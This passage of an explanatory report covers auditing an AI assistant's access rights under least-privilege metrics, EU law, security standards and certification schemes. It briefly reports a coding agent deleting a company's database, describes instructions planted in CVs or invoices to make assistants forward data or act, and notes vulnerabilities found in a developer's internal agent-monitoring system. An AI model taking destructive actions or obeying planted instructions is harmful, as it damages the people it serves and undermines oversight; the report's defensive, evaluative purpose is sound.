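The applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied held 683 permissions on average but needed only 2.4. The medians were much closer, at 9 and 1. Wildcards, which are entries that grant many permissions at once, explain the large gap between the averages. Only 23% of the applications had wildcards, but those applications held about 98% of all the permissions in the study. The size of a wildcard is itself uncertain, since the paper gives the number of operations in `s3:*`, which covers AWS's file storage, as 106 in one place and 229 in another.

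A count of operations also doesn't show how much data each one reaches, and some of the most dangerous excess permissions are few in number. Twelve applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, for example by switching off logging, and none needed those permissions.

An auditor can weight each excess right by the harm it could do. In the invoice example, suppose moving mail, changing drafts and deleting drafts each have a weight of 1, because people can easily undo them. Sending mail, changing mail rules, posting entries, editing suppliers, starting payments, running a shell and connecting to other websites each have a weight of 10, and the other four rights each have a weight of 3. Removing the three least harmful rights lowers the number of excess rights from 14 to 11, but lowers the total weight only from 85 to 82. Removing the rights to post entries, edit suppliers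 and start payments also leaves 11 excess rights, but lowers the total weight to 55.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and adding them up can hide one very dangerous right among many harmless ones. Kang and colleagues instead base their security score on the most severe known flaw behind any permitted system call. This score exposes the worst case but doesn't improve when the operator removes calls with less severe flaws. It makes sense to report both the total and the worst right. Neither captures dangerous combinations, such as reading private mail and connecting to other websites, so the auditor should list those separately.

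### What to report besides excess

A company can reach zero excess by making a system nearly useless, so the audit should also measure what the restrictions cost:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harm-weighted excess | sum of the weights of rights in G − N, with the worst right and dangerous combinations listed |
| False denials | legitimate operations refused, divided by all legitimate operations attempted |
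| User burden | approval requests per 100 tasks, and the time people spend on them |
| Delay | extra time per task, for a typical task and for the slowest 5% |

The audit report should give the number of runs behind each figure and the versions of the model, prompts and tools. If 600 runs produce no false denials, the true rate of false denials could still be as high as about 0.5% (at 95% confidence). The same limit applies to the rate at which a right is used if it goes unused in 600 runs.

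These measures can conflict. If the company issues the backup right only when the month-end archiving fails, the assistant holds no standing right, and the administrator has to approve perhaps one request a month. But if archiving fails on a Saturday and the administrator is away until Monday, the assistant will be idle for two days. The company may accept that delay for invoices, whereas a hospital might reasonably leave a similar recovery right in place.

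## Which laws, standards and certificates already ask for least privilege?

A company that audits its invoice assistant's access in late 2026 mostly does so by choice. The EU AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, don't mention least privilege and don't apply yet. Older security standards call for it, but they were written for computer systems in general. Some newer AI certificates also mention it, but they often cover who can access the model and much less what the AI system itself can access.

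Laws bind everyone within their scope. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A company usually has to satisfy an outside assessor to get a certificate, but nobody checks whether it follows guidance.

### Cybersecurity and logs in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). Entering invoices isn't a listed use, so the invoice assistant probably falls outside these rules. But if a software company adapted it to read job applications from a mail folder and rank the candidates, this hiring assistant would be high-risk, and the company, as its "provider", would have to comply.

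The cybersecurity rule in *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter "their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must deal with poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

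Limiting access rights can be a way to comply, although they aren't on this list. For example, without the right to send mail, the hiring assistant couldn't obey an instruction planted in a CV to forward other people's applications. A provider that left this unneeded right in place might have trouble arguing that its measures suited the risk. But the Act lets providers choose their measures, so a provider could instead keep the right and try to filter out planted instructions.

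A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database without any attack from outside. A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers ordinary mistakes like this. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, with the help of technical and organisational measures. Narrower tokens would be one such measure, though again the article doesn't name them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, the corresponding rule for general-purpose models.

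The Act is more explicit about access in one case, when companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias. They must control and document access to the data so that only authorised people can see it.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require other systems to record which token they used or who delegated which rights to them.

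A provider could therefore keep logs of inputs and outputs that are of little use in an access audit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical event logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, partly because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is an interpretation of Article 12, and regulators may accept less.

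### Who checks compliance, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers to check their own systems through "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system and checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. The hiring assistant's provider could complete this assessment without any outsider looking at the assistant's tokens.

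Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (European standards the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The Commission can extend this procedure to the other seven areas.

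AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product law requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself make an outside assessment necessary. Where the product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

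A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving the hiring assistant the right to send rejection letters might qualify, even if its code and model stayed the same. A provider that documents access rights in the original assessment can more easily tell when a new right requires another assessment.

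The Omnibus also postponed these duties. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The late arrival of technical standards is one reason given in the Omnibus for changing the Act.

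### The Cyber Resilience Act as another route

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), comes closer to requiring least privilege. It covers "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Several of its duties match the kinds of access in an AI system:

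| Duty, where the product's risk assessment shows that it applies | What it could mean for a company selling an invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Protect the product against unauthorised access | check each caller's identity and rights |
| Limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces | leave out the plug-ins for browsing and running commands |
| Ship the product with secure default settings | start with read access to one folder |
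| Process only the data that the product's purpose requires | fetch one message, without the earlier correspondence |
| Record access to data, services and functions, unless the user opts out | log each draft and the token used to create it |
| Keep a machine-readable bill of materials (a duty for every product) | list at least the components that the product uses directly |

The bill of materials only has to cover the top level of dependencies, so a library inside the PDF converter might not appear. A company that later hears of a flaw in that library could search the list and find nothing.

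These duties fall on the manufacturer. A company that builds an assistant only for itself isn't selling a product, although the software it buys to build it may be covered. The manufacturer also can't control what access the customer later grants. It can design its assistant to work with a token for one folder, but the customer can still issue a token for the whole mailbox.

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. The rules are stricter for some products that protect other products, including hypervisors and container runtimes, which many AI sandboxes depend on. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

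The European Commission's *Article 42* connects the two Acts. A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. A provider can therefore meet the AI Act's general cybersecurity requirements by following a law that is more specific about interfaces, unauthorised access and components.

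An EU cybersecurity certificate is a second way to show compliance with Article 15. Under Article 42, regulators presume that a certified system complies, but only with the requirements the certificate covers. The EU's first certification scheme is based on Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of products. If a certificate covers only the server's operating system, it provides no evidence that the hiring assistant's mail token is narrow enough.

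### General security standards

NIST's *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use and other organisations can adopt voluntarily, has a separate control for least privilege, AC-6. It covers processes as well as people, and its optional additions include regular reviews of privileges and logs of privileged actions. Another addition prevents specified software from running with more privilege than the user who started it, which would help with some confused deputies. A companion control, CM-7 (least functionality), covers unneeded software and services.

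The controls an agency must start from depend on how much harm a breach could do. NIST's baseline for low-impact systems includes CM-7 but not AC-6, the least-privilege control. An agency that classed its AI assistant as low-impact could therefore follow the baseline without applying AC-6, even though excess access might be what would make a failure serious.

NIST is also adapting these controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system, with separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise software agents. One of its questions is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Both documents are proposals for further work, so an auditor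 can't use them as requirements.

*ISO/IEC 27001* is an international standard for managing information security, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. Its list of controls covers granting, reviewing and removing access rights, restricting privileged access, and controlling which software people install. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, so a reader has to check whether that scope includes the AI assistant and the services it uses.

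*ISO/IEC 42001* does the same for AI management. Its controls cover responsibilities, impact assessments, data, system life cycles and suppliers, but none is specifically about access rights. A company could hold both certificates and still give its assistant a token for the whole mailbox, because neither standard specifies which rights a particular system may have. An auditor might notice, depending on the company's own rules and the sample the auditor chose.

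### Standards still in preparation

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, *prEN 18282*. The draft entered public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of Article 15 it covers.

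The draft covers only risks specific to AI. Conventional security requirements for the underlying computer infrastructure still apply, but they are outside its scope. This could leave out much of an assistant's access, because a token with too many scopes or a container with unnecessary root powers is a security problem even without AI. A provider might therefore need other standards to control the same assistant's kernel and API rights.

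The standard's contents list, published by the German standards body DIN (2026), is organised mainly by type of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, the standard has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Another heading covers generative models, but none of the headings mentions access rights.

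The standard may still cover access, even though its headings don't mention it. The draft defines "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack, and restricting an agent's tools would fit that definition. It also defines planted instructions, which it calls "indirect prompt injection", and attacks that run code when a program loads a model. The detailed measures for any of these could include limits on access. Only the full text shows how much the standard requires, and it may change after the enquiry.

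Work on evaluating AI products is at an earlier stage. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists ISO/IEC AWI 26160, an international project begun in February 2026 to extend Common Criteria and its evaluation method to AI functions. "AWI" stands for "approved work item", which means the standards committee has agreed to develop the standard but hasn't finished it.

### A HITRUST requirement and its score

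HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, offers a certification for AI systems. Companies add it to one of its three ordinary assessments, called e1, i1 and r2, and an external assessor tests the controls. Requirement 11.01cAISecSystem.8, published by HITRUST, has five parts, which HITRUST calls evaluative elements. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice assistant:

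| Element | What the organisation must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | limit interaction with the live model through APIs, following least privilege | only the assistant's runtime can call the model |
| 2 | do the same for interaction through the AI application | only the accounts clerk can start a run |
| 3 | do the same for any agents, plug-ins and similar tools | the PDF converter can't send the model its own requests |
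| 4 | follow its policy on approving, withdrawing and regularly reviewing this access | a manager reviews the list of callers every quarter |
| 5 | follow its policy on authentication | each caller proves its identity |

Three of the five elements name least privilege, but they restrict who or what can reach the model. In the access matrix, these limits would be in the model's column, whereas the main concern with the invoice assistant is its row, which lists what it can reach. A related requirement, also from HITRUST, limits who can read or change the deployed model's files, so it also covers a column.

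HITRUST's *AI security requirements* lists seven requirements on access to the AI system. Judging by the titles, "GenAI model least privilege" is the one that most closely concerns the assistant's own access rights. A customer who wants assurance about what an agent can do should ask for the results on that requirement.

The assessor scores each requirement at up to five levels of maturity. Version 4.1 of the scoring rules, by HITRUST (2023), combines how many elements the organisation covers with how strong its evidence is. The resulting rating earns a fixed share of the points for that level:

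| Rating | Range | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | 0–10% | 0% |
| Somewhat compliant | 11–32% | 25% |
| Partially compliant | 33–65% | 50% |
| Mostly compliant | 66–89% | 75% |
| Fully compliant | 90–100% | 100% |

The r2 assessment, the one with the longest-lasting certificate, uses all five levels, with the weights given in Vanta's *HITRUST control maturity scoring rubric*. Implementation counts most because it concerns how the control performs and what evidence supports it, as Wipfli's *HITRUST scoring 101* explains. An invented result for the requirement above might look like this:

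| Level | Weight | Finding | Share of points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 15 | a written policy covers all five elements | 100% | 15 |
| Procedure | 20 | written instructions cover four elements | 75% | 15 |
| Implemented | 40 | four elements work on every system in scope | 75% | 30 |
| Measured | 10 | the control's owner regularly measures all five | 25% | 2.5 |
| Managed | 15 | no process exists for handling the problems found | 0% | 0 |
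| Total | 100 | | | 62.5 |

The measurement scores only 25% because the person responsible for the control produces it. Full points require an independent metric that the organisation tracks over time against a stated target. An independent auditor's regular count of excess rights, weighted by harm, could be part of that metric.

The total can hide a serious gap. Suppose the company gets full points at every other level but doesn't restrict agents and plug-ins in practice. It has implemented four of the five elements, or 80%, so it loses a quarter of the 40 points for implementation and scores 90 out of 100. A customer worried about agents would learn more from the result for element 3 than from the total.

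An assessor can also follow the sampling rules and miss excess access. For a group of fewer than 50 similar items, such as accounts or servers, the assessor has to test at least three. If a company has 40 tokens, one of them far too broad, and the assessor draws three at random, the chance of picking the broad one is 3 in 40. An automated control may need only one test if the assessor checks both its configuration and its result. One test can show that a gateway enforces its rules, but the assessor also has to check whether those rules allow more than the task needs. HITRUST's example tests for this requirement have the assessor confirm that the restrictions exist, but they don't give a method for finding the smallest sufficient set of rights.

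A new or repaired control must operate for at least 90 days before the assessor tests it. An r2 certificate lasts two years, with an interim assessment after the first year, while the other two certificates last one year. These periods suit stable business systems better than an agent whose model and tools might change every month. A company could pass the assessment and connect its assistant to a payment service the following week, long before the next scheduled check.

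### The AI Controls Matrix, agent certificates and guidance

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a voluntary catalogue of controls that companies can use for their own reviews or for outside assessments. Its general least-privilege control comes from the alliance's older catalogue for cloud services. The matrix is more distinctive in dividing the work among different roles, with separate guidelines for each.

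An auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* checks, for example, that security scans before release are part of the development process and that the provider documents its use of the cloud platform's logs. An auditor following its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* looks for audit requirements in the customer's vendor contracts and examines how the customer monitors its employees' use of AI tools. If a vendor supplied the invoice assistant, the vendor would have to show that the software can work with narrow rights, and the company would have to show that it had granted only those, so a complete audit would have to cover both.

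At least one certificate is designed for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. Its requirements include limits on agents' tool calls and access to data, so it covers what an agent can access as well as who can access the model. An insurer has a financial reason to care whether such controls work. But the standard is new, and a certificate is informative only if it identifies the agent, tools and permissions that the assessor tested.

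The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the most direct of the non-binding guidance. It puts least privilege first among its safeguards and divides responsibility among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. For the invoice assistant, responsibility could reasonably be divided so that the developer builds tools that work with narrow rights, the company grants only the rights needed to process its invoices, and the cloud platform offers permissions fine-grained enough to make this possible. Nobody certifies compliance with the consensus, but a buyer can write the recommendations into a contract.

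### Coverage compared

The table covers the main laws, standards and certification requirements. A dash means the instrument has no specific control for that kind of access. None of the instruments sets specific limits on system calls or GPU driver requests, so a company has to work out those limits from more general rules.

| Instrument | Kernel | APIs and tools | Data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
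| AI Act, Article 15 | general security duty only | general security duty only | poisoning and confidentiality attacks | tampered pre-trained components |
| Cyber Resilience Act | limited attack surface | protected and limited interfaces | only what the purpose requires | bill of materials for direct dependencies |
| NIST *SP 800-53* | least privilege for processes | least privilege, unneeded services off | least privilege | unneeded software restricted |
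| *ISO/IEC 27001* | privileged access restricted | access rights granted and reviewed | access restricted | software installation controlled |
| *ISO/IEC 42001* | – | – | quality and origin, but not access rights | tools documented, suppliers managed |
| *prEN 18282* (draft) | conventional infrastructure is out of scope | no separate heading | poisoning and confidentiality attacks | poisoned models |
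| HITRUST AI certification | mainly the underlying assessment | access to the model, and a separate requirement on model privilege | access to data used for AI | origin and integrity checks |
| AI Controls Matrix | general least-privilege control | general least-privilege control | general least-privilege control | supply-chain controls |

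## How would a certification body evaluate an AI system's access rights?

A certification body could treat the list of an AI system's access rights as a security claim and have an independent laboratory try to disprove it. Common Criteria evaluations already work this way for firewalls, routers and operating systems. The procedure suits access rights fairly well, but it depends on the product staying the same after evaluation, and AI systems rarely stay the same.

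### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Suppose a software vendor sells the invoice assistant to other companies and wants a certificate for it. The vendor first writes a security target, a document that states the product's security claims and the parts they cover, which are called the target of evaluation. Everything else, such as the customer's mail provider, belongs to the "operational environment". *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of failed evaluations, stresses that the laboratory examines only what the security target claims.

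Many product categories, such as application software, have a Common Criteria protection profile, a standard set of requirements that lets buyers compare products. The US scheme expects a product to match its profile exactly. Many other countries still use evaluation assurance levels, which grade how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level doesn't mean the product has more protections.

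The laboratory installs the product following the vendor's guide, runs tests, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a technical report. A certifying authority reviews this work before anyone issues a certificate. More than thirty countries recognise the results. According to Patel, an evaluation routinely takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The EU's version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Vendors can't assess their own products. The assurance level depends on how hard the laboratory looks for exploitable weaknesses, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Substantial" assurance covers levels 1 and 2, and "high" covers levels 3 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 are normally open only to smart cards, certain secure hardware and products with a specially listed profile, so an AI assistant would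 probably reach level 3 at most.

An EUCC certificate or its accompanying report must specify whether the evaluation covered the whole product or only parts of it. The certificate normally lasts up to five years. During that time, the vendor may advertise a product as certified only if it is identical to the one tested, and must watch for new vulnerabilities, including those in known dependencies.

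### A protection profile for AI

Ilyes Azouani of the French company CLR Labs presented a protection profile for AI systems at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome on 1 October 2026 (ICCC, 2026). The talk's abstract, *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), describes a modular profile that covers machine-learning systems in general. According to the abstract, current evaluations concentrate on exploiting the model itself, while the new profile uses vulnerability analysis and ordinary penetration testing, in which testers attack a system as an intruder would. The testers target AI-specific assets as defined in *prEN 18282*, the draft European cybersecurity standard.

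An attack on the invoice assistant's model might alter an invoice image so that the model misreads the amount. A penetration tester might instead try to replace the model file or reach the assistant's tokens from the PDF converter. Access rights largely determine whether the tester's attacks succeed, so an access evaluation could fit well into such a profile. But the abstract doesn't mention least privilege or list the profile's requirements, so it is unclear whether a product with excess access could pass.

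Evaluators haven't settled on one approach. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes an international project, ISO/IEC 25959, to adapt the rating of "attack potential" (a measure of an attacker's time, skill and equipment) to deep learning. France's cybersecurity agency and the company Serma also presented a proposal at the ICCC conference for evaluating products that contain AI.

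Under some AI audit catalogues, auditors certify a model's statistical performance rather than its access rights. An auditor defines the kind of input, such as typed German invoices, draws a sample and measures how often the model makes mistakes. A company that relies on the invoice assistant needs to know this error rate, and an access evaluation wouldn't reveal it. But the assistant would get the same score whether or not its access token allowed it to start payments.

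### Step 1: Draw the boundary

The six-step evaluation below combines Common Criteria procedure with methods for auditing access. It isn't an official scheme. In the example, the vendor supplies the assistant's software, its kernel profile and a setup guide, while the customer supplies the mailbox, the accounting account and the tokens.

The vendor first decides which parts the certificate should cover:

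| Inside the target of evaluation | Outside, in the operational environment |
|---|---|
| the assistant's program, including the runtime that checks tool calls | the mail and accounting services |
| the model file | the server's hardware |
| the PDF converter and its sandbox | the Linux kernel and GPU driver |
| the kernel profile and firewall rules | the customer's clerk and administrator |
| the setup guide and the token settings it prescribes | changes the customer makes later |

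According to Patel, the evaluation boundary can be too broad or too narrow. If it is too broad, the vendor has to produce evidence about parts it doesn't control. Including the accounting service, for example, would stall the evaluation because the vendor couldn't supply that service's design documents. If the boundary is too narrow, the certificate leaves out parts that customers rely on. A certificate for the model file alone wouldn't cover the assistant's tokens.

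The third mistake is to leave too much to the environment. If the security target lists "the administrator issues suitable tokens" as an assumption, the laboratory has no reason to check the tokens. One such assumption may be reasonable, but many can leave little to evaluate. The token settings therefore belong inside the boundary, even though the customer creates the tokens.

A certificate can also leave out the feature a buyer cares about most. In March 2025, the security company Clavister announced that its "AI-powered" firewall software, cOS Core 15, had received a Common Criteria certificate. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the security target did not include the software's AI functions. The certificate may be sound for the firewall, but it provides no assurance about the AI.

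Patel advises vendors to name who will supply the evidence for each component before they fix the boundary in a contract. For the invoice assistant, this would quickly expose an undocumented PDF library.

### Step 2: Write a claim that can fail

"Every right the assistant holds is listed and justified" is a better claim than "the assistant's access is appropriately restricted", because a single unlisted right would disprove it, while nobody can tell what would disprove the vaguer claim.

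Let L be the vendor's list of rights, and G the rights the assistant actually has after a customer follows the setup guide. The claim has two parts:

1. G ⊆ L, meaning that every right the assistant has is on the list.
2. Every right in L has a justification that the laboratory can test.

Without the second part, the vendor could satisfy the claim by listing every right it could think of. G also has to cover the assistant's effective access, or the vendor could move a dangerous right into a helper service and leave it off the list.

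The invoice assistant's vendor lists the ten rights that the earlier audit found necessary. It says the assistant needs to read the backup folder to recover after a failed month-end archive.

### Step 3: Collect inventories, policies and logs

Under the EUCC rules, the vendor must give the laboratory and the certification body all the information they need, including details of the source code where necessary. An access evaluation would need three kinds of records:

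| Evidence | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Inventories | the bill of materials, the software image's digest, and each token's owner, scope and expiry date |
| Policies | the tool list, the Landlock and seccomp rules, the firewall rules and the accounting role |
| Logs | kernel, API and delegation logs from the acceptance tests |

Each record has to identify the version it describes. Patel reports that vendors often submit documents written for another purpose, such as a technical description put together from product datasheets. A brochure may advertise that the assistant "integrates with your accounting software", but an evaluator needs to know which operations the assistant can perform in that software.

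The laboratory should also plan how to record refusals, which are much harder to document than successful operations. Patel gives the example of a device that rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. A recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed, but not why. The invoice assistant's runtime should therefore log the reason each time it blocks a call.

### Step 4: Compare the list with the installed system

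Evaluators next install the assistant on a clean server, using only the setup guide. They read its rights from the kernel and the two online services, without relying on the vendor's description, and compare them with the vendor's list. Any right that the assistant has but the vendor didn't list disproves the vendor's claim. The vendor may also have listed rights that the assistant lacks, perhaps because someone copied the list from an older version.

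The evaluators then restart the server and compare again. Patel notes that security settings don't always survive a restart, and that a guide may omit the step that saves them.

In the example, the guide tells the customer to give the assistant the accounting system's ready-made "purchase entry" role. This role allows the assistant to create drafts, but also to edit supplier records. The assistant therefore has eleven rights, one more than the vendor listed.

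### Step 5: Test independently

The evaluators attempt operations that the assistant should be unable to perform, including all 14 that the earlier audit classified as excess. For each operation, they first plant instructions in test invoices to see whether these get the model to perform it. They then bypass the model and make the request directly with the assistant's credentials and process rights. The direct attempt matters more because a model that ignores a planted instruction in one test may follow it in the next.

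A refused request shows that an assistant's access is restricted only if the request was refused because the assistant lacks permission. If the evaluators try to post draft 881 and the accounting service replies "draft not found", the result doesn't show whether the assistant may post entries. The evaluators should first confirm that an authorised account can make the same request successfully on the test system. They can then restore the draft and repeat the request with the assistant's token, which should produce a "permission denied" error.

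The assistant's system refuses 13 of the 14 operations, but the direct request to change a supplier's bank details succeeds. The planted instruction fails because the runtime has no tool for editing suppliers. An attacker who stole the token could still change the bank details directly, and the company's next payment to that supplier would go to the attacker.

Removal tests then check the ten listed rights. One test has to make the month-end archiving fail. If the product has no supported way to trigger that failure, the laboratory may need a special test version from the vendor. Patel points out that the laboratory is then testing a slightly different product from the one customers receive.

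He also warns that standard tests check requirements one at a time and can miss interactions between them. This is a serious weakness for access rights, since rights that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Ten rights form only 45 pairs, so evaluators can review every pair by hand. One pair that deserves attention is the right to read invoices and the right to connect to an accounting service that also hosts other companies' accounts.

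### Step 6: Decide, and list the changes that reopen the certificate

Here a major finding disproves the claim or exposes customers to serious harm. A minor finding leaves a gap in the evidence or the justification. The invoice assistant has one of each:

| Finding | Grade | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prescribed accounting role allows the assistant to edit suppliers, which is neither listed nor needed | major | prescribe a role that can only create drafts, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for the accounting system |
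| The assistant can always read the backup folder, but the justification covers only month-end failures | minor | grant the right only after a failure, or explain why it has to be permanent |

The assistant fails for now. EUCC allows a certificate only if the laboratory finishes its evaluation "without objection", and the laboratory would clearly object to the supplier-editing right. The vendor can resolve the minor finding in writing.

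The certificate also needs rules for later changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added definitions to EUCC. A major change is one that may weaken the assurance expressed in the certificate, and it should lead to a re-evaluation. A minor change doesn't weaken that assurance, and the vendor can usually handle it through maintenance. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. For the invoice assistant, the certification body might apply these definitions as follows:

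| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Corrected wording in the user manual | record the change |
| New model with the same rights | repeat the removal tests and the tests with planted instructions |
| New tool or broader token scope | re-evaluate |
| PDF converter moved into the main process | re-evaluate, because the converter gains the assistant's rights |
| Accounting service adds an operation to the assistant's role | test the role at once, and re-evaluate if the assistant has gained a right |

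The EU rules are ambiguous about the last change. They define major changes to include changes to the product's environment that may weaken its assurance, but their examples of minor changes include environmental changes that don't modify the product. If the accounting service lets the "create drafts" role start payments, the assistant's software stays the same but its access becomes much more dangerous. The certificate should therefore explicitly list this kind of change as a reason for re-evaluation.

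Security patches need a faster procedure. The original EUCC rules let a vendor include its patching process in the evaluation. The vendor can then release a fix for a confirmed critical vulnerability while the laboratory re-evaluates the product, provided the vendor submits the patch within five working days. The 2025 regulation also amended the annex containing these rules.

### What access do the evaluators need?

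Evaluators need to see a system's real permissions, but a person who can read every configuration, token and log is a security risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) discusses this problem for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It proposes "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices and have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

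They recommend that these assessments cover the permissions of the developer's internal AI agents. Evaluators could examine which tools and data the agents can reach, how they obtain credentials and computing power, and who approves increases in their permissions. Charnock and colleagues argue that a copy of the system made for outside testing may not match the real one, because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions.

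Two early engagements show why the terms of access matter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. Their visit grew from two days to six, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

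Neither engagement was a full review of permissions, and Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of one. Their proposal is reasonable but has little direct evidence to support it so far.

The proposal applies least privilege to the evaluators too. Developers would give evaluators no more access than staff with similar duties have, log what they do and be able to revoke their access quickly. Evaluators might have to use company-managed devices and submit their notes for screening before taking them away. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason. Otherwise, it could cite security to hide an AI system's excess access.

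Evaluating the invoice assistant requires much less:

| Resource | Evaluator's access | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy of the assistant | full control | invented invoices and no real money |
| Live configuration | read | only to confirm that it matches the test copy |
| Live tokens | read their scopes and expiry dates | no access to the tokens themselves |
| Live logs | read | names and bank details removed |
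| Vendor's source code | read | on the vendor's own computers |
| Customer's ledger and mailbox | none | – |

These rights should expire when the evaluation ends, but the laboratory's records remain. EUCC requires laboratories and certification bodies to keep them for at least five years after a certificate is withdrawn. The records could describe in detail the assistant's access and its past weaknesses, so the laboratory has to protect them as carefully as the vendor protects its product.

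### Nine kinds of failure

Patel identifies nine kinds of failure in Common Criteria evaluations. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invoice assistant:

| Failure | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The boundary is in the wrong place | the certificate covers the model but not the tokens |
| The product can't meet its protection profile | the profile requires a local audit log, which the assistant lacks |
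| The product behaves differently from the claim | the assistant has eleven rights, and the vendor listed ten |
| The evidence doesn't support the result | a log shows that a request failed, but not why |
| The vendor can't document its cryptography | nobody can explain how a bought-in library generates its keys |
| Tests are thin where testing is difficult | nobody tests a failed month-end archive |
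| Buyers overestimate the search for vulnerabilities | the laboratory considered only attackers with basic skills |
| The guide doesn't produce the tested configuration | a missing step leaves the firewall off after a restart |
| The product or its settings change after certification | an administrator widens a token and never narrows it again |

According to Patel, vendors can prevent seven of the nine through their own decisions. The other two, the limited search for vulnerabilities and the changes after certification, follow from how Common Criteria works. He based his classification on public documents and on his own work at one US laboratory from 2019 to 2021, mainly with network and server products. He explains how evaluations fail but gives no figures on how often. AI products may also fail in other ways.

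Boundary mistakes take a lot of work to correct late because the tests and documents all depend on the boundary. Patel cites a 2015 Canadian security target whose revision history shows that the vendor expanded the boundary after the certifier commented. In another security target, for Red Hat's JBoss software, the vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one.

Drift after certification is harder to prevent. When a vendor releases a security patch, customers may have to choose between installing it and keeping the exact version that the laboratory tested. An administrator might also have a sensible reason to give the invoice assistant access to a second mail folder during a busy week, then forget to remove it. The customer gets no warning that the certificate no longer describes their system.

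EUCC requires national authorities to check at least 4% of certificates each year, selected based on risk. If they checked only that minimum and selected at random, about four in five certificates would go five years without a check. These checks also concern the certified product, so they may not reveal what individual customers have changed.

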